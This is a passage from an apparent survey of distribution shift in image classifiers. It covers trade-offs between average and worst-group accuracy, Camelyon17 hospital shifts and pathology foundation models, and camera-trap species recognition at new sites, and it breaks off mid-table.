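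Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, measured the same loss when choosing when to stop training. Their study covers 20 algorithms, 12 data sets and more than 10,000 trained models. On CelebA, stopping where average accuracy peaked gave a worst-group accuracy 18.6 points below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping where worst-class accuracy peaked reduced this gap to 5.0 points. Computing worst-class accuracy requires only ordinary class labels, not knowledge of the groups. It probably works on CelebA because the rare group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class, blond people, so a model that has trouble recognising the group also loses accuracy on the class.

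### When the average rises and the minority loses

These comparisons involve a handful of methods. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, plotted many more models trained by plain ERM. For each data set they trained 500 networks, one for every combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. In their basic set-up, 90% of the training data comes from a majority subpopulation and 10% from a minority, while the OOD test set has equal numbers of both. The two accuracies are then fixed mixtures:

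ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

Suppose model A scores 90% on the majority and 60% on the minority, while model B scores 95% and 45%. A has an ID accuracy of 87% and an OOD accuracy of 75%. B has 90% and 70%, so it is more accurate than A on the ID data but less accurate on the OOD data.

More generally, if a model gains g points on the majority and loses m points on the minority, its ID accuracy changes by 0.9g − 0.1m and its OOD accuracy by 0.5g − 0.5m. ID accuracy rises while OOD accuracy falls exactly when m is between g and 9g. In the example, g is 5 and m is 15, which is between 5 and 45.

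| Minority loss for each point the majority gains | Change in ID accuracy | Change in OOD accuracy (50/50) | Change in minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.85 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| 3 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −3 |
| 12 | −0.3 | −5.5 | −12 |

In the first row, accuracy on the minority group falls even though overall ID and OOD accuracy both rise. A plot of ID against OOD accuracy would hide this decline, while a plot of ID against worst-group accuracy would show an inverse correlation for the same models.

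The range also depends on the training mix. If the majority makes up a share r of the training data, the upper limit is g · r/(1 − r), which is 19g at 95% and 1.5g at 60%. When the data is more imbalanced, minority accuracy can fall further while ID accuracy still rises.

### The moon shape

Liang and colleagues found such trade-offs in real networks. When they plotted models' minority accuracy against their majority accuracy, the points lay close to a curve, which they call a moon shape. Along one stretch, models with higher majority accuracy consistently had lower minority accuracy. Past a turning point, both accuracies rose together. The curve appeared on Waterbirds, on pictures of cats and dogs in which most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors, and on a four-class subset of CIFAR-10. The plots of OOD against ID accuracy were also curved.

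The mixes in these data sets differed from the basic 90/10 split. In this version of Waterbirds, the background matched the bird in 80% of cases. "Majority" meant all birds on water, including landbirds, for which the water is misleading, so it doesn't correspond to the common groups in the first table of group sizes.

A thin curve is surprising because models could also fall on the straight line between any two dots. If a biased coin toss decides which of two models answers each picture, varying the bias moves the mixed model's accuracies along that line. Accuracies on the coloured digits followed such a line when a model used colour on a random share of the pictures, but those of the photograph networks were far from it.

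The curve persisted under most of the changes the researchers tested. It appeared at each training length, in networks with and without pretraining, and in models trained with group DRO or IRM. A three-dimensional version appeared with three subpopulations of equal size, so the curve does not require imbalanced subpopulations.

Three other data sets had a rare subpopulation but no link between subpopulation and label. In one, 83% of the training pictures were product photographs and the rest were clip art of the same kinds of objects. The relation between the two accuracies was only slightly curved, and probit scaling made it straight. With a spurious correlation, the relation stayed curved even after probit scaling. A rare subpopulation alone therefore seems compatible with accuracy on the line.

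A controlled experiment on the CIFAR-10 subset of birds, cars, horses and planes supports this more directly. The task was to tell things that move by air from things that move on land, and the spurious feature was whether the picture showed a vehicle or an animal. Every training set had 10,000 pictures, with 5,000 per class, 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. Only the strength of the link between "air" and "vehicle" varied. The curve bent more as the link grew stronger, so the link itself is the likely cause.

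Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. It gives the accuracy gap between the two subpopulations as

gap = [P(Y=1) · P(Y=0)] / [P(Z=1) · P(Z=0)] × |π₁ − π₀| × |TPR − TNR|

Y is the class and Z marks whether an example belongs to the majority. π₁ and π₀ are the shares of class 1 and class 0 that belong to the majority, and their difference measures the spurious correlation. TPR and TNR are the model's accuracies on class 1 and class 0. If the classes are equal in size, π₁ = 0.85 and π₀ = 0.35, the majority makes up 60% of the data. A model with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 80% is then 5.2 points more accurate on the majority than on the minority. Changing a classifier's threshold raises one class accuracy and lowers the other along a curve, which could explain the bend.

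However, the derivation assumes that once the class is known, the image carries no further information about the subpopulation. This is false for Waterbirds, where the background is visible in the image. The formula describes a model that favours one class, which hurts whichever subpopulation has more of the other class. Because it doesn't describe a model that uses the background to predict the class, the experiment is better evidence than the theorem.

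Because of the curvature, methods that estimate OOD accuracy from unlabelled images overestimated it on the data sets with spurious correlations.

### Following each run epoch by epoch

Teney and colleagues looked for the same conflict within single training runs. On Waterbirds, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and also trained linear classifiers on the features of a frozen one. They trained with ERM, class balancing, a correction for changed class frequencies and two versions of mixup, which trains on blends of examples. They repeated every experiment with ten seeds and plotted the accuracies after each epoch, or pass through the training data. In each run, they marked the epoch with the highest ID accuracy and the one with the highest worst-group accuracy.

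Models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower worst-group accuracy, both within a method and across methods. The two accuracies also peaked at different epochs, so stopping training at the best ID epoch would have kept a model with lower worst-group accuracy than the same run reached at another epoch.

The study also found this trade-off in a text task, WildTime-arXiv, where the model sorts abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 subject categories and the OOD abstracts come from a different period. A small language model, BERT-tiny, trained with the same methods and number of seeds, again had its best ID and best OOD accuracy at different epochs. The dataset has no constructed groups, so the trade-off is not just a result of pasting birds onto backgrounds. It is also harder to explain here, because the study does not identify which features of the abstracts stopped predicting the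 category.

The downward slope within each method is stronger evidence than the different peak epochs or the trade-off between methods. Two noisy curves rarely peak at the same epoch, so the marked epochs would probably differ even if average and worst-group accuracy generally rose together. Balancing and frequency correction are designed to sacrifice accuracy under the training proportions, so some of the trade-off between methods is built into the comparison.

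The pattern did not appear in every task. When models predicted whether patients would soon return to hospital, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together, and balancing the classes improved both. The two also mostly rose together on yearbook portraits from different decades, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

In the Waterbirds test set, as Sagawa and colleagues built it, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The background is therefore uninformative in the test set as a whole, and misleading only within the two rare groups. Teney and colleagues instead describe the link between bird and background as reversed in the test set. An inverse correlation with worst-group accuracy does not require a reversal like the one in the coloured digits.

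### Whether the benchmarks measure one thing

Waterbirds, CelebA and similar benchmarks may not all measure resistance to spurious features, since a method that does well on one often doesn't do well on the others. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies across benchmarks. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and results on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of objects in varied surroundings, were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

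Yang and colleagues had already offered a likely reason, because they separate four problems that can occur together:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute, such as the background, is a spurious feature.
- Attribute imbalance: some attribute values are rare in training.
- Class imbalance: some labels are rare in training.
- Attribute generalisation: some attribute values at test never occur in training.

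Under this classification, Waterbirds combines spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance, while CelebA has spurious correlation and class imbalance. NICO++ has no spurious correlation, but it has both kinds of imbalance and attributes that are new at test time, and its smallest group has no training pictures at all. Existing methods helped with only some of these problems. Retraining just the final layer of a network on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where spurious correlation dominated and by 11.9 where class imbalance did. It gained nothing under attribute imbalance. Where test attributes were new, it lost 0.4 points; correcting for a misleading background does little to help a model that has never seen the relevant surroundings.

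Bell and colleagues propose three tests of a benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks of similar difficulty should rank methods similarly. For the third test they need a measure of how far the spurious correlation is what makes the task hard:

K = log [ P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ERM model) ]

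The reweighted model gives examples from small groups more weight in training. A high K means the reweighted model explains the worst group's labels much better than ERM does. K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. A copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds also has a K of 1.32, and K rose when the researchers strengthened the link between label and attribute.

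Waterbirds and CelebA did comparatively well on all three tests. ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition on altered backgrounds, failed all of them. Its ERM accuracy hardly differed between groups, so it had no clear worst group to improve.

The third test is somewhat circular. K is high where reweighting helps, and many of the compared methods are forms of reweighting, so benchmarks with similar K could agree for that reason alone. The result still supports using Waterbirds and CelebA as examples of spurious correlation, but not as proxies for subpopulation shift in general.

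Worst-group accuracy also has limits as a target. Yang and colleagues found that it rises with accuracy on a group-balanced test set, but falls as worst-case precision rises. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. About 20 of every 1,000 men in CelebA are blond. A model that correctly identifies 18 of them but also labels 98 other men blond has a precision of 16%, while one that identifies 9 and mislabels 5 others has a precision of 64%. The first model is much more accurate on blond men, the worst group, but most of the men it labels blond are not.

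### Recent methods and larger pretraining

The trade-off with average accuracy may not be inherent in the task. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, compare many methods in a setting where group labels are unavailable for both training and model selection. These are some of their CelebA results:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
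|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 95.9% | 48.3% |
| ERM | 95.0% | 57.6% |
| Classifier retraining | 94.1% | 69.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 93.6% | 73.7% |
| Diverse prototypical ensembles | 89.8% | 81.9% |
| MARLA | 95.2% | 82.8% |

In the first five rows, methods with higher average accuracy have lower worst-group accuracy. MARLA, the method that Gourabathina and colleagues propose, does not follow this trend. Its worst-group accuracy is 25 points higher than ERM's, with no loss in average accuracy. It starts from an ERM network and finds the directions in the network's internal features along which low-confidence errors concentrate. It then learns a small correction to the network's outputs along those directions only. Two other methods in the comparison, SELF and EVaLS, also depart from the trend, with low scores on both measures.

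Their Waterbirds averages are harder to interpret. ERM scores 84.1%, compared with about 97% in the 2019 experiments. The lower figure is probably the plain average over the balanced test set, which would make it an OOD accuracy. If so, MARLA's rise to 93.7% on that measure doesn't show whether it loses any ID accuracy on the birds.

The comparison also leaves open whether much larger pretrained models still show the gap, because its image networks are all ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, the same size as those used in 2019. In earlier work, Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy improved consistently when they moved from standard ImageNet pretraining to ImageNet-21K, a larger version with many more classes, and again when they moved to the still larger SWAG, but these gains do not show that the gap closes. More varied pretraining data probably includes more birds away from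 their usual surroundings, which would make models less likely to rely on the background.

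## Pathology slides from a new hospital

Researchers chose the misleading feature in the coloured digits and the bird photographs, but nobody knows beforehand which features will mislead a model on tissue slides from a new hospital. The standard test of this kind of shift is Camelyon17-WILDS, one of ten data sets in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in practice.

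The slides hold thin sections of lymph nodes from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. Each input is a 96-by-96-pixel patch from a scanned slide, and the model predicts whether it contains tumour. A patch counts as tumour if at least one pixel in its central 32-by-32 square lies inside a region that pathologists outlined as tumour, and as normal if the square has no tumour and at least 20% normal tissue.

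Five Dutch centres supplied ten slides each. *EP-SAM* (2024) lists them as the university medical centres in Nijmegen (Radboud) and Utrecht, the Rijnstate and Canisius-Wilhelmina hospitals, and the laboratory LabPON. Koh and colleagues divided the patches as follows:

| Part | Source | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 slides from three hospitals | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same 30 slides | 33,560 |
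| Validation hospital | 10 slides from a fourth hospital | 34,904 |
| Test hospital | 10 slides from a fifth hospital | 85,054 |

Half the patches in each part show tumour, so guessing gives 50%.

Koh and colleagues provide no separate ID test set, so they measure ID accuracy on the ID validation patches, which come from the same slides as the training patches. They cut each slide in steps of 32 pixels, so neighbouring patches overlap by two-thirds, and an ID patch can share most of its pixels with a training patch. ID accuracy therefore measures performance on an easier task than classifying patches from new slides from the training hospitals.

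All five hospitals use the same two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei purple and most other tissue pink. But *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) points out that small differences in the stain and the staining procedure give each hospital's patches a slightly different colour. Scanning and patient populations can also differ, though earlier work cited by Koh and colleagues found that staining was the main source of variation. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so it is probably harder than a typical new hospital.

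### Ten seeds, ten results

Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, from scratch with ten different seeds and otherwise identical settings. They did the same with three methods designed for distribution shift. Two of these, IRM and group DRO, have already appeared. The third, CORAL, penalises differences between the training hospitals in the means and covariances of the network's features. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds in parentheses:

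| Method | Test hospital | Validation hospital | ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3% (6.4) | 84.9% (3.1) | 93.2% (5.2) |
| Group DRO | 68.4% (7.3) | 85.5% (2.2) | 93.7% (5.2) |
| IRM | 64.2% (8.1) | 86.2% (1.4) | 91.6% (7.7) |
| CORAL | 59.5% (7.7) | 86.2% (1.4) | 95.4% (3.6) |

CORAL has the highest ID accuracy and ties for the highest accuracy at the validation hospital, but it has the lowest accuracy at the test hospital. It scores 10.8 points below ERM there, more than three times the standard error of the difference, so random seeds are unlikely to explain the gap. The gaps between the other methods are less certain. The validation hospital scores are somewhat inflated because Koh and colleagues stopped each run where that score peaked.

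Most of the drop in accuracy at the test hospital is due to the shift rather than to its tissue being harder to classify. Koh and colleagues checked this by moving one of the hospital's ten slides, about 6% of its patches, into the training set and testing on the other nine. ERM's accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the same network can do much better on this tissue after training on a small sample of it.

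Some training runs did well at both the familiar and the new hospital, but Koh and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them using only the training and validation data. Because results vary between runs, they ask that submissions on this data set report ten seeds, instead of the three required for most of the others.

### What widens the scatter

Miller and colleagues trained a much wider variety of models on these patches, including many image architectures and simpler models built on random features. Among models with about 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. R squared was 0.40, compared with 0.984 for their satellite images.

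They then changed one part of the procedure at a time to look for the cause:

| Procedure | R squared, single runs | R squared, averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopping at the best ID accuracy | – | 0.77 |
| Stopping at the best accuracy at the validation hospital | – | 0.46 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Training with altered colours | 0.77 | 0.95 |

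Averaging ten runs of each model left R squared unchanged, even though it reduces the standard deviation due to seeds from 6.4 points to about 2. The scatter therefore can't come only from random variation between runs. Some architectures or settings must do fairly consistently better at the test hospital than others with the same ID accuracy.

Pretraining on ImageNet did not help. Stopping at the best ID accuracy helped a good deal, but Miller and colleagues leave the reason open.

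Colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours of the training patches to imitate the differences between hospitals, had the largest effect. It raised average accuracy at the test hospital considerably and removed much of the scatter, which is the study's best evidence that colour is a main cause. Since all the models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues caution that weaker models might not follow the same tight line.

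### Ten slides make a small test set

The 85,054 patches in the test set are not independent samples, because patches from one slide show the same piece of tissue, stained and scanned together. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pathology models, reports that each hospital's tumour patches are concentrated in two or three of its roughly ten slides. A model that misreads the shade of one such slide can misclassify thousands of patches.

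The effective size of a test set is the number of independent examples that would estimate accuracy equally precisely. If the 85,054 patches were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. If they are only as informative as 100 independent examples, the standard error is 4.6 points, and equally good models could easily score ten points apart.

Miller and colleagues tested whether having few distinct originals could weaken the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, using CIFAR-10 and its replica CIFAR-10.2 instead of tissue slides. They kept only two classes, airplanes and cats, drew k pictures per class, and made randomly altered copies until the test set had 10,000 pictures again. With one or two originals per class, the two accuracies followed a line only loosely; R squared rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as k increased.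 Doing the same to the training set had much less effect, and R squared was 0.89 even with two originals per class.

The simulation shows that a few independent test images can produce this kind of scatter, but not that they do so in Camelyon17. They can hardly be the whole cause, because the models trained with colour jitter were tested on the same ten slides and their accuracies lay much closer to a line. The two explanations are compatible, since models differ in how they handle unfamiliar colours, and a model that handles them badly will misclassify many of the test patches that share them.

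### A falling trend inside the scatter

So far the pattern looks like underspecification. Teney and colleagues found something more specific in the same data by looking at one network at a time. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They took the ten DenseNet-121 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds and froze everything except the last layer. Each network then turns a patch x into a fixed list of features, h.
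2. They trained a new last layer, which is a linear classifier on h, with ERM. They used ten seeds and every training length from one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers across the ten networks.
3. They repeated this with a method that trains 24 classifiers side by side and pushes them to use different features. This gave 24,000 more.
4. They plotted ID accuracy against accuracy at the test hospital, with a separate plot for each of the ten networks.

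The third step is necessary because ordinary training produces little variety. The usual training problem for a linear classifier on fixed features has no separate local optima, so different seeds produce nearly the same classifier.

The method adds a second term to the usual loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ · diversity loss

diversity loss = Σₓ Σᵢ﹤ⱼ ∇ₕgᵢ(h) · ∇ₕgⱼ(h)

The sums run over all training patches and all pairs of classifiers. Here gᵢ(h) is the score that classifier i gives to its top-scoring class, and the gradient ∇ₕgᵢ(h) gives the rate at which that score changes with each feature. For a linear classifier, this gradient is the list of weights for that class. The dot product of two classifiers' gradients is 1 if both have weights (1, 0), and so rely on the first feature, but 0 if one has weights (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). Minimising the diversity loss pushes the classifiers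 towards different features, while the classification loss keeps them from losing all their accuracy. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 and trained 24 classifiers at a time because these values gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

For nearly every network, ordinary ERM classifiers with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. This pattern appeared across training lengths, while changing the seed of the last layer made little difference. The diverse classifiers showed the pattern more clearly and over a wider range, and some had lower ID accuracy and higher accuracy at the new hospital than any ERM classifier. For some networks, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

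### How pooling hides it

Suppose the classifiers on network A score 96.0% ID and 82% at the new hospital after two epochs, and 96.4% and 78% after ten. Those on network B go from 96.0% and 66% to 96.4% and 62%. Within each network, accuracy at the new hospital falls by 4 points as ID accuracy rises. If a researcher plots only the ten-epoch classifiers, both have 96.4% ID accuracy, so the two dots form a vertical line. Plotting all four classifiers does not help much, because the 16-point gap between the networks is so much larger than the 4-point fall within them that the correlation is only −0.24.

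Using their real data, Teney and colleagues kept only the ERM classifiers trained for ten epochs, plotted all ten networks together and got a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had described. A study comparing finished models from many architectures would most likely show the same pattern.

The experiment does not identify which features cause the fall. Each training hospital contributes as many tumour patches as normal ones, so the hospital alone does not predict the label, but the individual slide might. If most tumour patches come from two or three slides per hospital while normal patches come from many, the exact shade of a slide partly predicts the label. A classifier that relies on shade would then gain accuracy on the ID patches, which come from the same slides, but not on patches from a new hospital. Drawing the ID patches from separate slides could test this conjecture.

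### How much the falling trend proves

The ordinary classifiers span such a narrow range of ID accuracies that Teney and colleagues had to enlarge the plots to confirm the trend. A fall in OOD accuracy over so small a range could be an accident of the test slides. Nearly all ten networks show the fall, but this is limited evidence against an accident because all ten were tested on the same few slides. Teney and colleagues also provide plots for the validation hospital, which are a better check because they use different slides. The problem matters even over a narrow range, because someone who selects by ID accuracy will take the highest score even if it leads by a tenth of a point.

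The restriction to the last layer matters more because the classifiers can only reweight features that a network has already learned. Training the whole network differently might produce features that raise both accuracies, but Teney and colleagues say that their diversity method had not been applied to whole deep networks because of the computation required. They also note that the best methods on this benchmark, which build in extra knowledge of the task, beat both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy of their own classifiers.

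*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports such an improvement without tissue-specific knowledge. Its model learns to generate tumour patches and normal patches, then classifies a new patch by picking the label under which that patch is more probable. Because the model has to account for the whole image, it has to keep learning after a few features are enough to predict the label. The model reached 98.3% ID accuracy and 90.8% at the test hospital, compared with 95.2% and 78.3% for ERM. Two other methods, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, were below ERM on both measures. Across these methods the two accuracies rise together, although Li and colleagues call their results on this data set noisy.

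The inverse correlation therefore seems to hold among classifiers that share one network's features, but the task itself does not impose it. Using ID accuracy to decide how long to train a last layer can favor a classifier with worse OOD accuracy, though ID accuracy may still be of some use for choosing between very different kinds of model.

### Why a later audit found a positive correlation

Salaudeen and colleagues, whose cut-off of 0.3 for accuracy on the line came up earlier, trained 944 models on Camelyon17 and tested them on two hospitals separately. Over all the patches of each hospital, they report:

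| Test hospital in the audit | Patches | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Part of the disagreement with Miller and colleagues is about terminology. For a line with a positive slope, an R squared of 0.40 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.63, well above the audit's cut-off. The same scatter plot can therefore count as accuracy on the line in the audit and as lacking a precise trend in Miller and colleagues' study.

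The audit also appears to have tested on hospitals other than the official validation and test hospitals, since neither of its patch counts matches theirs (34,904 and 85,054). If each count covers one whole hospital, both hospitals must be among the three normally used for training, because no others in the data set are large enough. The audit's models would then have trained on other hospitals, probably including the visually distinctive one that makes the official test so hard. The choice of hospital matters, because the audit obtained 0.99 at one and 0.80 at the other.

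A third likely reason is the range of models. The audit includes many architectures, both pretrained and trained from scratch, with varied settings. For a line with slope a, R squared depends on how much the models' ID accuracies vary:

R squared = a²V / (a²V + s²)

V is the variance of ID accuracy on the probit scale, and s is the typical distance of a dot from the line. With a slope of 1 and s = 0.4, R squared is 0.36 when the standard deviation of ID accuracy is 0.3, and 0.80 when it is 0.8. The dots are scattered just as widely around the line in both cases, so adding weak models to a comparison can raise the correlation without making it easier to choose between good ones.

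The Spearman correlations support this reading. They use only the models' ranks, so a few very weak models cannot dominate them, and they are much lower than the Pearson correlations. If the two accuracies were jointly normal, a Spearman correlation of 0.48 would mean that the model with higher ID accuracy also does better at the new hospital in about two out of three pairs, and 0.81 would mean about four out of five. Correlations of this size help to rule out poor models but are weak evidence for choosing the best one. Each figure is also an average over a whole hospital, and the audit found large subsets of patches at both hospitals where the correlation was negative.

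### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Many pathology systems now train a small classifier on features from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a vast collection of images, instead of training a network from scratch on a few dozen slides. If those features depended only on the tissue, a change of hospital would matter little.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced the robustness index. For each image, the index takes the 50 images with the most similar features and divides the number that share its cancer type by the number that share its medical centre. If 30 share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the ratio is 0.75. A value above one means that the features group images more by biology than by centre.

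Only one of the models in that study, Virchow2, scored above one. All of them strongly encoded the medical centre, and their features clustered more clearly by centre than by tissue or cancer type. The study also looked at "same-center confounders", images from the same centre with a different cancer type. These are the neighbours most likely to mislead a classifier that relies on similarity.

*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses a different measure of the signature, the silhouette index, which is high when slides from one centre lie close together and far from those of other centres. The index ranged from 0.028 for the model KEEP to 0.686 for PLIP. Models with low values tended to have a high robustness index, so the two measures broadly agree even though they were computed on different tissue.

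*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) examined how robustness varies within each model and found that no model was uniformly robust. Some models consistently gave biology more weight than technical differences, but where and how badly they failed depended on the context. So a hospital cannot safely assume that a model with a good average index will be robust on its own slides.

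A hospital signature in the features does not have to harm a classifier, which can learn to ignore it. *PRISM* tested this on Camelyon17 by training on one hospital and testing on another, for all 20 ordered pairs of the five hospitals. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen tumour patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The averages over all pairs and six amounts of labelled data were:

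| Foundation model | AUROC at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.849 |
| PLIP | 0.966 |
| CONCH | 0.984 |
| Midnight | 0.989 |
| GigaPath | 0.992 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.992 |
| UNI | 0.994 |
| Virchow2 | 0.995 |

CLIP, which was trained on general web images and captions, scores far below the pathology models. Virchow2, which had the best robustness index in the 2025 study, ranks first among the pathology models, and PLIP, which had the strongest signature in the skin data, ranks last. This is consistent with a weaker signature helping, but the models also differ in size and training data, so the ranking cannot isolate the effect of the signature.

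These figures are not comparable with the 70% accuracy of the networks trained from scratch. AUROC only measures whether tumour patches rank above normal ones, whereas accuracy also depends on the cut-off between the two labels. Suppose a classifier gives normal patches scores from 2 to 4 and tumour patches scores from 6 to 8, with a cut-off at 5. If a new hospital's stain adds 2 to every score, tumour patches still rank above normal ones and AUROC stays at 1. But normal patches now score from 4 to 6, so the classifier labels about half of them as tumour and accuracy falls to about 75%. This risk is realistic, since PRISM found that calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, depended mostly on which hospital the patches came from. Camelyon17 is also public, so its slides may have been in some of the foundation models' pretraining data.

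### Correcting for the stain

Koh and colleagues describe two kinds of correction. Stain augmentation varies the colours of the training images so that a model learns not to depend on them. The colour jitter in Miller and colleagues' experiment is an example. Stain normalisation instead converts all images to one standard colouring. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which specialised augmentation closed the gap between familiar and new hospitals on a variant of this data set. They consider both kinds of correction reasonably effective in at least some settings, but regard reliable use across many hospitals as an open problem.

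Both corrections require someone to know that colour is the problem, so Koh and colleagues keep one leaderboard for methods that use colour-specific techniques or pretraining and another for general-purpose methods that use neither. A high score on the first may show that a team knew what to correct, which is useful for a pathology laboratory but is weaker evidence about shifts whose cause is unknown.

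Researchers can also try to remove the hospital's signature from a foundation model's features. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tries this on ten models, including Virchow2 and H-Optimus-0. It measures the robustness index on PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. PathoROB covers differences in scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols as well as staining, so it can reveal signatures that a colour correction would leave in place. A better index is only indirect evidence of better diagnosis, because removing the hospital's signature could also remove information about the tissue. Accuracy on labelled slides from hospitals outside the training data is a more direct test.

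## Wildlife cameras at new sites

Wildlife cameras raise the same problem as hospitals, but with hundreds of data sources instead of five. Biologists monitor animals with camera traps, which are cameras fixed at one spot outdoors that take pictures when they sense heat or motion. A model that identifies the species in each picture saves biologists much of the sorting.

A wildlife camera stays in one place, so its pictures have nearly the same background. The light also changes in a regular daily pattern. Each site has its own mix of species, which makes the background a spurious feature. Suppose 90% of the animals at one camera are coyotes and 90% of those at another are rabbits. A model that recognises only the site and always answers with the most common species there would be right on 90% of new pictures from both cameras, but it would have no basis for identifying animals at a third.

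### Familiar and unfamiliar sites

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much worse a classifier performs at new sites. They picked 20 camera locations at random from a collection in the American Southwest, so the sites had broadly the same animals and differed mainly in their surroundings. The 57,868 pictures fall into 15 animal classes plus empty frames.

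| Use | Sites | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 familiar sites, even days | 13,553 |
| ID test | The same 10 sites, odd days | 15,827 |
| OOD test | 9 other sites | 23,275 |

Beery and colleagues used the remaining site and some of the even-day pictures for validation. They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have added seasonal changes in vegetation and species to the in-distribution test.

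"Recognition in Terra Incognita" reports results for Inception-v3, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on wildlife camera pictures. On whole pictures, its error rate was 19.1% at familiar sites and 41.0% at new ones. On pictures cropped to the animal, the rates were 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping removes most of the background and nearly halves the gap, from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points. But on the probit scale the gap shrinks only from 0.65 to 0.54, so much of the apparent gain comes from crops being easier to classify at all sites. The background seems to explain only part of the gap between familiar and new sites.

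Doubling the training images from the same sites, from half to all of the available data, raised accuracy on cropped images from new sites only slightly, from 83.0% to 83.4%. Detecting animals generalized to new sites better than classifying them. The detectors' average precision fell from about 77% at the training sites to about 71% at new ones, and this gap almost vanished when they could use the clearest frame of each sequence.

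In these results, accuracy fell at new sites, but the classifier trained on crops was more accurate than the one trained on whole pictures at both familiar and new sites. Two classifiers are too few to show a trend between accuracy at familiar sites and accuracy at new ones.

### What changes from site to site

*Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of species identification in Colombia, points out that vegetation and camera placement can change independently of the species. Image quality can too. *WildIng* (2026), which uses the Terra Incognita pictures to test models across continents, lists poor light, motion blur, plants in front of the animal and animals too close to the lens. At night, some cameras use infrared light and others use a white flash. Many of these problems also occur at familiar sites, so an ID test already includes them, but Beery and colleagues' detectors worked better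 despite them at the sites they had been trained on.

The effect of species frequencies is harder to assess. Beery and colleagues found a similar mix of species in their two test sets and concluded that the mix probably doesn't explain the higher error rate. But their comparison pools nine sites, and a single camera records only the mix at its own site. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, examined 546 cameras and found that the two most common species make up about 71% of a camera's pictures on average.

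As with the majority and minority groups in the bird photographs, a change in the mix of animals can reverse which of two models is more accurate, even if neither gets better or worse at recognising any animal. A model that is better on deer but worse on foxes may be more accurate than the other at a site with mostly deer but less accurate at one with mostly foxes.

The mix of species also changes at a single camera over time. Jeon and colleagues add up the absolute changes in each species' share of the pictures from one interval, usually 30 days, to the next, then average over all intervals. Two of their example cameras scored 0.12 and 0.77. The sum counts each shift twice, as a gain for one species and a loss for another, so 0.77 means that on average about 39% of the pictures in effect switch species from one interval to the next.

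Training on such data can lower accuracy. BioCLIP 2, a general model for recognising species, averaged 75.8% per-species accuracy on 20 of the cameras without any training there. After Jeon and colleagues trained it further on everything each camera had recorded so far, its accuracy on the following interval was 53.2%. Using a loss function that corrects for unequal species frequencies, together with a method that updates few weights, raised accuracy to 82.2%. The imbalance between species therefore probably caused much of the drop, though the backgrounds had also changed between intervals.

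### Why rare species make the metric matter

As with the rare bird groups, a model can ignore rare species at little cost to its plain accuracy, yet ecologists often care most about exactly those. Macro F1 instead gives every species the same weight. For each species, it combines precision P, how often that answer is correct, with recall R, the share of that species' pictures that the model identifies:

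F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the plain average of these values over all species. Suppose a test set has 900 deer, 90 foxes and 10 bobcats. One model labels all 10 bobcats as foxes and makes no other mistakes. Another recognises every bobcat but labels 40 deer as foxes.

| Mistake | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
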